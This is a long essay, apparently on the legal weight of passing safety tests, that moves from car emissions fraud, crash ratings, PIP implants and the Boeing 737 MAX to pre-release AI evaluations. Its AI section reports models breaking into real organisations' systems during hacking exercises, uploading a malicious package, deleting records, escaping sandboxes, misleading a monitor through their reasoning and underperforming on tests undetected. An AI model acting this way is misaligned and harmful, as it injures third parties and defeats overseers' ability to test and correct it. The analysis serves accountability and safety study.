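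Daihatsu stopped shipping all of its models. Japan's transport ministry withdrew approval for three small truck models whose airbag tests were false, and retested the cars still in production. By April 2024 it had found that these cars met the standards and allowed shipments to resume. Daihatsu recalled more than 300,000 cars of two related models because their doors might stay locked after a side impact, which could delay a rescue.

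So most of the cars were probably about as safe as their certificates implied, although for up to three decades nobody outside the company had good reason to believe it. After the ministry ordered other manufacturers to check their own records, Toyota disclosed that it had tested some cars with an 1,800-kilogram barrier instead of the required 1,100-kilogram one, which broke the rules even though it made the test tougher. A court that treated a pass as decisive would have to rule on whether an error like that cancels the protection.

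### How a pass became a de facto safe harbour

No law required the EPA to stop investigating a car once it had passed. The agency knew that carmakers might design around the tests. It announced in 1972 that it would not certify cars with defeat devices, and two years later it brought a case against Volkswagen for failing to disclose two devices on about 25,000 cars. The EPA Office of Inspector General lists five more cases before 2015 involving cars and light vans, against companies including Ford, General Motors and Honda.

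The agency gave the inspector general three reasons for missing Volkswagen's later fraud. Diesels were a very small share of American cars, so it had not thought they needed special attention. Volkswagen had not disclosed the software. The agency also relied on its standard test schedules, which the software could detect. Regulators kept checking cars after certification, and from 2004 manufacturers also had to test privately owned cars at about 10,000 and 50,000 miles. Repeating a test helps to catch worn-out parts, but a car whose software detects the test can pass every time.

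In Europe, officials had even more reason to doubt the laboratory results. ICCT (2014) collected road measurements from 15 diesel cars, which on average emitted about seven times the newest European NOx limit. All but one of the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to an EU working group drafting a road test. Meanwhile, the laboratory result still determined whether a car could go on sale. For CO2, the official figure also counted towards each carmaker's legal target, so regulators had little reason to pursue a car that burned far more fuel on the road.

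The Japanese ministry depended on information that Daihatsu controlled. Officials attended some tests, but for others the company ran the test and submitted the data. A better test would not have helped much, because staff could have falsified its results too.

In the Volkswagen and fuel cases, carmakers could profit from the difference between the test and the road only because they knew exactly what the test involved. A pass protected carmakers as long as officials checked the results by repeating the same test. Volkswagen lost that protection when researchers with no role in approving cars measured emissions in a different way, and Daihatsu lost it when an insider spoke up.

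### What the certificates were worth in court

Once prosecutors could prove that Volkswagen had cheated, its certificates were useless as a defence and became part of the case against it. Volkswagen had labelled each imported car as meeting the emissions rules. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, one of the company's three felony convictions was for importing the cars by means of these false statements. Volkswagen also had to retest its cars on the road with the same type of equipment used to uncover the cheating.

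Courts also convicted individuals. In 2017 an American court sentenced Oliver Schmidt, who had managed Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan, to seven years in prison. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud and sent two of them to prison. Rupert Stadler, Audi's former chief executive, received a suspended sentence for fraud in 2023. Volkswagen had settled its own claim against him for €4.1 million in 2021, but Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Dieselskandal* (2026) puts his share of the damage at about €300 million. An appeals court in Celle overturned the settlement in October 2026, according to ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026).

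German buyers also won compensation. In 2020 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, held that Volkswagen had to take back a buyer's car and refund the price, minus an amount for the distance driven. In 2023 the court rejected carmakers' argument that the official approval of a model prevented civil courts from finding that it contained a defeat device. It also allowed buyers to claim 5% to 15% of the purchase price even if the carmaker had only been negligent. But a carmaker can still escape liability if it proves that the authority had approved the specific device in all its details, or would have done so, because the carmaker's mistake about the law would then have been unavoidable.

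The US Supreme Court drew a similar line when it protected the catheter in *Riegel* but not the pacemaker wire in *Lohr*.

This record shows that a pass does not give a dishonest company permanent immunity, but it can still allow harm in the meantime. Volkswagen had sold the cars for about six years before regulators accused it, and nearly all of the compensation for individuals went to owners. *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health* (Barrett et al., 2015) estimated that the extra pollution from the smaller-engined cars would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States. Nobody can identify the people who died from it, so their families could not sue. The settlements did set aside nearly $3 billion to reduce pollution elsewhere.

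### Whether better-rated cars save lives

Crash ratings have a better record than the emissions tests. In *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes* (2011), Eric Teoh and Adrian Lund of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined ten years of American crashes in which something struck the driver's side of a car. They compared models by their rating in the institute's side test, all with standard side airbags. A driver in a car rated good was 70% less likely to die than one in a car rated poor. The reduction was 64% for cars rated acceptable and 49% for those rated marginal. For frontal crashes, the institute reports a smaller difference of 46% between cars rated good and poor in its older frontal test.

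Careful drivers may choose highly rated cars, and heavier cars protect their occupants better whatever their rating. Teoh and Lund adjusted for drivers' age and sex and for the type and weight of the car, but they could not adjust for everything. They counted only people already in a side crash, which removes some of the advantage of careful driving. The steady improvement from one rating to the next would also be hard to explain if the test measured nothing. Teoh and Lund were evaluating their own employer's ratings, although insurers have a strong financial interest in knowing which cars injure people.

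These crash tests probably worked better because they reproduced the harm. In the side test, a heavy barrier strikes the car much as another vehicle would, and the car's steel can't behave differently in a laboratory than on the road. A carmaker that strengthens the driver's side to earn a good rating also protects the driver. By contrast, carmakers improved fuel consumption in the laboratory partly through conditions that drivers never meet.

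Even a good crash test becomes less useful as cars improve. By 2021 nearly every new model earned a good rating in the institute's side test, yet side crashes still accounted for nearly a quarter of deaths among car occupants. The institute made the barrier heavier and raised its speed from 31 to 37 miles per hour. Of the first 20 small SUVs to face the new test, only the Mazda CX-5 earned a good rating. A good rating in the old test still meant that a car was safer than earlier cars that had rated poorly, but buyers and juries could no longer use it to distinguish between new cars.

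### Testing on the road

A week after it accused Volkswagen, the EPA told carmakers to expect additional tests under any conditions that drivers might reasonably meet. It now varies the standard driving schedules, uses new ones and measures exhaust on the road. Carmakers can't prepare software for a test they haven't seen. Using unseen tests also matters for AI models that can recognise when they are being tested.

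The new tests soon caught another company, Fiat Chrysler, which the agency accused in January 2017 of using an illegal device in diesel Jeep Grand Cherokees and Ram 1500 pickups. West Virginia University also tested these vehicles. *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars* (Besch, Chalagalla and Carder) reported NOx emissions of 4 to 8 times the limit from 2015 Jeeps in city and rural driving, and up to about 25 times the limit from Rams on the motorway. Fiat Chrysler's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2022. The EPA Office of Inspector General judged that the new system gave reasonable assurance of catching fraud, but asked the agency to formally define the role of special testing and make better use of roadside sensors.

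The European Union went further and made a road test a condition of approval for new car models from September 2017. At first, diesels could emit 2.1 times the laboratory NOx limit on the road, and the EU later cut this to 1.43 times. Even under the lenient first version of the rule, the German motoring club ADAC found in 2019, newly approved diesels emitted about three-quarters less NOx than the generation before. But the road test also has published limits on temperature, altitude and driving style, so a carmaker can still design a car to pass only within those limits.

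A new laboratory test for fuel consumption helped less. The EU phased it in from 2017, and it included faster and more varied driving. The gap between official and real CO2 emissions fell from about 37% for cars registered in 2016 to 8% for those tested under the new rules in 2018, then started to grow again. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) takes its most recent figures from fuel meters, which the EU has required in new cars since 2021. Readings from about 8 million cars put the gap at 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for 2023. Fuel records kept by drivers gave a lower figure of 11% to 12%, which was also rising.

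Plug-in hybrids, which have both a rechargeable battery and a combustion engine, did much worse. Those registered in 2023 emitted about five times as much CO2 on the road as in the official test, mainly because the test was based on far more battery-powered driving than people actually do. Official emissions from all new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by only 15%, or by 1% if zero-emission cars are left out.

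The meters at least let regulators see when a test no longer matches emissions on the road, and adjust it. According to New Mobility News' *ICCT* (2026), the EU corrected its assumption about plug-in hybrids in 2025 and plans another correction for 2027, but a draft proposal would suspend later ones. Díaz and colleagues want the EU to also lower a carmaker's future emissions targets in proportion to any growth in the gap between its cars' laboratory and road emissions, so that the company would gain nothing from lowering emissions only in the laboratory.

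## AI evaluations before release: what a pass shows

Crash ratings predicted deaths fairly well because steel bends the same way in a laboratory as on a road. An AI model's behaviour depends on the text it receives, including any hints about whether its surroundings are real, so it may behave differently in ordinary use than in a test. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic later admitted that it had no warning of this behaviour from its pre-release checks.

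### What a developer can claim

When a model passes an evaluation, its developer can truthfully claim that the version tested, with the prompts and tools used, did not show a particular behaviour or ability in a given number of attempts, which is a much weaker claim than that the model is safe.

*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Singapore's government technology agency tested two chatbots before opening them to the public. The team wrote 1,600 basic prompts that might draw out harmful content, unqualified advice or political statements, then applied standard attack templates to them to produce 33,600 harder ones. A chatbot's safety score was the share of prompts it handled safely.

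A chatbot that handled all 1,600 basic prompts safely could still fail on about one such prompt in 530, because a chatbot with that failure rate has a 5% chance of passing all 1,600. At that rate, it would fail nearly 1,900 times if the public sent it a million similar prompts. Even this estimate assumes that the public's prompts resemble the test's.

Goh and colleagues warn that a perfect score "does not imply zero risk". They don't recommend a general pass mark, since the acceptable level of risk depends on what the chatbot is for. They add that a chatbot with a poor score may still be fit for release if other measures, such as making users log in, reduce the danger.

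### The break-ins during Anthropic's tests

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which its Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target's computer. It was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did because of a configuration error. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that stop customers from using its models for hacking, which is normal in such exercises. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

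Anthropic is most worried about the case involving Mythos 5. The model registered an account with PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

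Another model, Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into an outside system. It stopped when it realised its mistake. The fourth case involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

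Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic checked it for misalignment, or behaviour that conflicts with its developer's intentions. At launch, Anthropic reported that the model showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. In the system card, the document on testing published with the model, Anthropic rated the alignment risk "very low".

After the incidents, Anthropic built new tests that recreated parts of them. In one, the model could solve a hacking exercise only by going outside the permitted targets. In another, it could finish a coding or engineering task only by probing or breaking out of its restricted environment.

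| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave its restricted environment |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% of runs | 70% of runs |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 had looked similar at launch, but in the hacking exercise Mythos 5 did something severely harmful twice as often as Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1 had a perfect record in one test and a worrying one in the other, so a developer that ran only the test with the perfect record could have reported no problems. In a third test, a simplified version of an attack by OpenAI's models, none of Anthropic's released models did anything wrong.

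These percentages don't measure how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use. Another AI system ran the exercises and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Anthropic also doesn't know how often customers give its models impossible tasks like these.

### Why a clean result can mislead

The audits missed the problem partly because nobody had thought to test for it. Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real. It has now added one, and is adding tests that run for thousands of steps or involve several models working together. These changes cover last summer's incidents, but Anthropic expects that other gaps remain.

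Testers can also fail to draw out a behaviour they are looking for, a problem known as weak elicitation. The research model that broke into an outside system stopped by itself in the original run, but when Anthropic re-ran it from various points in the transcript, it continued the attack most of the time. Anyone who had seen only the original run would have thought the model safer than it was.

A model might also do badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform in tests of its abilities without detection when instructed to do so. This doesn't show that Astra underperforms when nobody asks it to. Still, a high score on a test of dangerous abilities proves that the model has them, while a low score, which a developer would cite in its defence, could also come from poor prompting or deliberate underperformance.

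A model may also have seen the test questions during training, which Goh and colleagues give as one reason not to rely on published safety tests. A model that has learned the expected answer to a question about poisons may still fail when the question is reworded. The risk grows when developers train models on the same kind of situation that they test. Anthropic now both trains and tests models on impossible tasks, and in training it rewards the model for giving up when it should.

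Anthropic tested whether this training has a wider effect by using 12 scenarios it had kept out of training. It scored how far each model twisted the evidence to justify carrying on, from 1 (best) to 10. A version of Mythos 5 from partway through training averaged 5.2, and the finished model averaged 4.1. A version given more alignment training averaged 2.8, so the improvement carried over to unfamiliar scenarios, though Anthropic designed both the training and the test.

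### When a model treats its surroundings as a test

The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model that can tell it is being tested might behave better than it would in real use. In Anthropic's incidents, the models' beliefs about testing seem to have made their behaviour worse. Mythos 5 treated the real internet as part of an exercise and attacked it.

The same thing happened in the recreated hacking exercise. In 76% of the runs in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, its written reasoning described the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, its reasoning treated the computers as real but the people and companies it met as bots or actors. Anthropic suspects that its models tend to reach such conclusions because many of their training environments are simulations.

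The model's explanation that it thought it was in a simulation may have been more of an excuse than the real reason for its behaviour. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Repeating the experiment in a safe environment can't settle the question, because the model would then be right that its surroundings are simulated.

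The model's written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's AI monitors. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the transcript included the reasoning, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. An evaluator who relies on a model's own account of its actions could make the same mistake.

### Changes after the test

Developers and their customers keep changing models after safety tests. Goh and colleagues cite research showing that a model's safeguards can weaken when it is trained further on harmless data, connected to a collection of documents, or given slightly reworded standing instructions. Businesses do all of these things when they turn a general model into a product. The developer's test result then covers a component of the product, not the whole product.

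A product can also be safer than the model inside it. Filters on Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. The automatic checks in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked two of them. A court considering an evaluation would therefore need to know whether the testers had examined the model alone or the product that injured the plaintiff.

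### How far the comparison with a defeat device holds

Like Volkswagen's diesel cars, a model that behaves well only under test can pass every time, so repeating the test won't expose it. Road tests revealed the problem in the cars, and AI developers have begun similar checks on models in use. OpenAI now monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use GPT-6 Astra with tools, though it relies on its own monitors' reports.

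The comparison fails on intent, because Volkswagen's engineers cheated on purpose, while nobody at Anthropic instructed Mythos 5 to treat the internet as a simulation. Anthropic searched its training data and found no single cause. Mild forms of the same twisted reasoning appeared in 3.4% of training episodes early on and 2.0% near the end, which suggests training wasn't rewarding it.

How much intent matters would depend on the rule. The English judge read the ban on defeat devices in a way that would exclude accidental differences between how a car performs in tests and on the road. The EU Court of Justice's focus on normal driving conditions suits AI better, because a developer's good intentions don't help a person whose records an AI agent deletes.

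Intent still matters for blame, and a developer's position changes once it has measured the difference. If it keeps citing the clean result without mentioning the problem, its conduct starts to resemble Volkswagen's. Anthropic published its findings, along with the Mythos 5 transcript, and OpenAI disclosed that Astra could underperform without being detected.

### What a pass would have meant for blame

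If the security company whose database Mythos 5 entered had sued Anthropic, the model's "very low" risk rating would have helped Anthropic very little. The rating covers the risk of catastrophic harm, and one stolen database password is far less serious than that. The company would also have complained mainly about Anthropic running the exercise with a model capable of hacking, its safeguards off and an open internet connection, and passing an alignment test doesn't answer that complaint. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been properly isolated.

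The rating would matter more if Mythos 5 had done the same thing while working for a customer. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely in ordinary use. If it did happen, the plaintiff's lawyer could tell a persuasive story about how the company chose which version to release.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first was trained with early versions of exercises that taught it to accept failure when a task was impossible. The second was trained without them and was also penalized in training for asking unnecessary questions. It did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake and thinks the omission probably made the model more misaligned.

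A jury could reasonably go either way on this. A small difference in a noisy test often means nothing, and Anthropic had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. On the other hand, a warning sign appeared and the company chose the version that customers would like better. Both versions passed, so the jury couldn't use the pass to judge whether the choice was careful. Under the complete defence in the March 2025 version of California's SB 813, a certificate for Mythos 5 would have ended the case anyway, unless Anthropic's misconduct was intentional.

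Anthropic also changed its account of the incidents. When it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its own break-in, it regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. TechSpot quotes the company as blaming a "failure of operational security". By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their actions reckless, and it regretted relying so heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

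A separate incident made the operational explanation harder to defend. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration error could not explain the connection.

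If regulators or courts had accepted the July explanation, they would have looked mainly at the partner's network settings. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff.

### A record of what the developer knew

Evaluations create evidence whether or not a model passes, and some of that evidence helps people the model injures. In its risk assessment of Mythos Preview, which it released to some users before Mythos 5, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It thought that the errors were tolerable at that model's level of ability but that they showed a standard of rigour that "would be insufficient for more capable future models." It later described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had ever trained, and a plaintiff's lawyer would cite both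 statements to argue that this standard was too low for Mythos 5.

Earlier system cards had also described milder forms of the behaviour in the incidents. Fable 5 had called price fixing unethical and then justified doing it in a simulated business, and Mythos Preview had searched a computer for users' credentials. Anthropic therefore describes the incidents as a more severe version of known failures. That may reassure engineers, but it would also make it easier to show in court that the harm was foreseeable.

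A company may also have evidence that it hasn't read. The incident with Opus 4.6 took place in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it in August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it. A later search of about 481 million found no other incidents as serious. Negligence also covers dangers that a company should have known about, so storing test records without checking them properly is risky.

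### How developers word their results

Anthropic states its conclusions on alignment as levels of risk. It rated Mythos Preview's overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and Mythos 5's alignment risk very low. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it changed the rating to "low rather than very low", explaining that incidents had made it less certain. The correction was honest, and it shows how little the original rating could have proved. A judge could not tell from the change in wording how much more likely a catastrophe had become.

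Some of the ratings depend on earlier ones. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5 deserved the same very low rating as Fable 5 because it was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying traits. But Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, and the audits of Mythos 5 had missed a serious problem. Any mistake in an earlier rating carries over to a rating based on it. Opus 5 did much better than Mythos 5 in the later tests, so the comparison may have been sound in this case.

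OpenAI also relies on comparisons. Its summary of GPT-6 Astra's safety describes the model as better aligned and harder to manipulate than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misalignment as Sol, but the summary doesn't give Sol's count. Fortune (2026) reports that Sol was one of the models involved in OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, so a buyer might reasonably want more than an improvement on Sol.

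The summary does include unfavorable findings, which a developer that wanted only a shield against blame would have left out. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes get past internal monitors when researchers told it to.

### Who sets the threshold

OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy. In early August, the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the framework's "critical" level for hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company was also rewriting the framework at the time because most of it dated from 2023.

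OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and announced that the model met the critical threshold. That result led to stronger protections, including tighter isolation of the model inside the company and an alignment test that can block internal use. OpenAI's policy then allowed the release, although "critical" sounds like a failing grade to an outsider and was the highest threshold anyone had publicly set for the model. Updating a three-year-old policy makes sense, but a company that can rewrite a threshold while its model is approaching it shouldn't get much legal credit for respecting that threshold.

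OpenAI has a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. In it, OpenAI explains that it will also keep using its Preparedness Framework, and that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. A court would have to ask which definition the testers had used before giving a pass any weight.

### When an evaluation stops a release

Evaluations can lead a developer to withhold a model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT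 and its coding tool Codex (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*).

OpenAI's decision to shelve a model it had announced and wanted to sell is good evidence that the tests are more than a formality. Outsiders learn little from a pass if every model passes, so the decision makes the company's other results more believable. If OpenAI later sold a model with similar levels of deception and that model harmed somebody, plaintiffs could also ask why the company had shelved one and released the other.

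But OpenAI both set the standard and judged that the model had not met it. Another developer could go ahead with the same results, and so could OpenAI next year under more commercial pressure. OpenAI says it had also paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in to improve its security. That pause followed an actual attack on another company, so it is weaker evidence of how OpenAI responds to a test result alone.

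### Whether developers cite their tests to critics

There seems to be no clear public case of a developer answering criticism by saying that its model had passed a test or that the government had examined it. The closest case came in August 2026, during a debate over whether the leading companies should pause. According to Axios, Anthropic argued that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its work. Anthropic used its own risk assessment to reject a demand for a pause, which is close to using a pass as a shield. But its argument depended on continuing safeguards, so others could still hold it to them.

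Developers mention outside testing more often before they are criticised than after. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic noted that METR's testing was consistent with the company's own conclusion about the model's ability to automate AI research. METR's endorsement didn't cover the alignment rating, but a hurried reader could easily think it did. OpenAI has cited developers' testing partnerships with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as a foundation for a federal law.

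### Government tests that cannot block a release

OpenAI set out its plan for that law in June 2026. Khan (2026) goes through the plan provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under the plan, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

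Congress would also set a deadline for the evaluation, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff, equipment or time, the developer could release the model "without penalty". As an invented example, suppose the deadline is 30 days, each evaluation takes one team four weeks, and CAISI has two teams. If three developers submit models in the same week, the third can release its model with no government evaluation. Khan points out that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI had the most models to evaluate. She suggests giving the agency enough money to keep up, or a limited extension when it runs late.

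OpenAI's plan has some advantages over the current voluntary reviews, whose details the government has not published. It would avoid giving one official the power to censor a product, and the published findings could greatly help an injured person who sues. If the developer had refused to add a safeguard that CAISI recommended, the plaintiff's lawyer would hardly need an expert to show that a safer design existed. Khan argues, though, that neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit would undo the harm from the worst disasters.

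Anthropic published a competing proposal eight days later. Its plan, modelled on aviation regulation, would let the government block a model that failed its tests or withdraw one already in use. A pass would then be closer to the FDA's approval of the catheter in *Riegel*, and a stronger argument for protecting the developer in court.

OpenAI's plan opposes "blanket safe harbors" and would keep developers accountable for severe harms. It doesn't define a severe harm or explain how compliance would affect a lawsuit. Khan wants Congress to state whether following the rules would protect a developer or only count as evidence of care. Unless Congress does, a developer whose model CAISI never got around to testing could still tell a jury that it had fully complied with the federal evaluation process.

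## Who tests, who pays, and who answers for a wrong verdict

CAISI is a government body, but most plans for checking AI models rely on private testers, and the developer would usually choose and pay them. Makers of medical devices and building materials have worked this way for decades, and aircraft makers go further by having their own staff do some of the regulator's checking. The record of these industries helps show how much a tester's verdict should count in a developer's favour, and whether injured people can recover anything from a tester whose verdict was wrong.

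### What TÜV Rheinland checked at PIP

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold silicone breast implants around the world. EU law required a certificate from a notified body, an organisation designated to assess whether certain products meet legal requirements, so PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. From late 2002, PIP filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of Nusil's medical gel, which TÜV had approved. By the time French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants. Health agencies advised many of them to have the implants removed because the implants might rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation.

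TÜV examined PIP's design file and its quality system, meaning its procedures for buying materials, making implants and checking them. It then returned periodically to check whether PIP was following those procedures. TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, according to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*. It announced every visit in advance, never examined an implant, and approved PIP each time. PIP's employees hid the industrial gel when they knew auditors were coming.

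PIP went bankrupt in 2010, so some of the women sued its insurer, their surgeons or their clinics, and thousands sued TÜV. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received her implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She claimed €40,000, arguing that TÜV would have uncovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's invoices and delivery notes.

Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law had required TÜV to do. The court answered, as summarised in *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine products or read the maker's business records. But if it has evidence that a product may break the rules, it must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties. The court also held that certification is meant to protect patients, but it left each country to decide when patients can sue. Schmitt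 lost her case in Germany a few months later. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same German court accepted that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients.

### The missing gel

In France, the main dispute was whether TÜV had had a warning. An appeals court in Aix-en-Provence cleared the company in 2015, but the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, overturned that ruling in 2018. In 2021 the Aix court found TÜV at fault in a second case, and the Cour de cassation (2023) upheld that finding.

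The evidence was a mismatch between PIP's gel purchases and its implant production. Its purchases of the approved gel fell sharply from 2002. In 2004 it bought none, yet it made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. TÜV's auditors had visited the purchasing department in November 2004, and they told criminal investigators that checking supplies of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, writing before this ruling, believed that PIP had forged invoices to make its gel purchases look normal. But the French courts found that PIP had deleted the industrial gel from its purchasing database and had not invented any purchases of the approved gel, so the gap was visible. It should have prompted an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the fraud because staff hid the industrial gel only when they expected an audit.

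TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) describes the company as a victim of a sophisticated fraud, and France's criminal courts agreed. The statement adds that the company's job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the implants. Both points are fair, but a company that was deceived may also have been careless.

The courts have found it harder to decide how much TÜV owes. The Cour de cassation sent that part of the case to a court in Lyon, because the Aix judges had held TÜV responsible for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began. In a separate case, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a Paris court limited TÜV's liability to September 2006 through April 2010, so a woman's claim may depend on when she had her operation. The Cour de cassation has since confirmed that a certifier can be liable for failing to carry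 out inspections that the circumstances called for, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026).

The sums are large for a certifier. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) accepted 13,456 claimants against TÜV and rejected 6,205. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports later awards to 13 women that averaged €16,555. If all 13,456 received that average, TÜV would owe about €223 million.

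The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices has since tightened the rules, requiring notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product. The Illinois audits of AI developers look more like TÜV's old visits, because the auditor mainly checks whether a company followed its own written framework.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

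The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees approve much of the work. Boeing pays the employees authorised to do this, but they are supposed to act for the FAA. The agency certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes.

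In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had added it because the MAX's larger engines tended to tip the nose up in some manoeuvres. MCAS acted on a single sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, and on both flights its readings were wrong.

Boeing designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended the software to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know this when they agreed that Boeing could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. They also did not know about a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will react within four seconds.

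Some of the authorised representatives knew about the problems. One asked colleagues in 2016 what would happen if the sensor failed or MCAS activated repeatedly. According to Business Jet Traveler, congressional investigators found that the representative didn't pass these concerns to the FAA and that Boeing didn't adequately change the design. An employee who reports a problem to the regulator may delay a project that the employer wants to finish. Boeing was also trying to avoid expensive simulator training for pilots, which would have made the MAX harder to sell.

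After the crashes, Boeing publicly maintained that the FAA had considered the final version of MCAS and found that it met every requirement. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, notes that Boeing and the FAA both defended the certification as compliant. The staff thought this made matters worse, because if an aircraft model could comply with the rules and still crash twice in five months, the rules needed fixing.

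Citing the certificate cost Boeing money. In April 2019 its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured the public that the certification of MCAS had no gaps. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what American companies tell investors, accused Boeing and Muilenburg of knowing otherwise. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million to settle, without admitting or denying the charge. Boeing had already admitted, in a 2021 criminal settlement worth more than $2.5 billion, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. That year it also accepted liability for compensating the families of those who died in Ethiopia.

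The families of those killed in the 737 MAX crashes had almost no prospect of recovering damages from the FAA. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the plaintiffs argued that the FAA had been careless in certifying a Boeing 707 on which a fire in a lavatory waste bin killed more than 120 people. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not allowed people to sue over how thoroughly the FAA chose to check a manufacturer's work, because that was a policy decision. That left Boeing as the main party to pay the families, and unlike PIP, it could afford to.

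### Failed tests behind the Grenfell certificates

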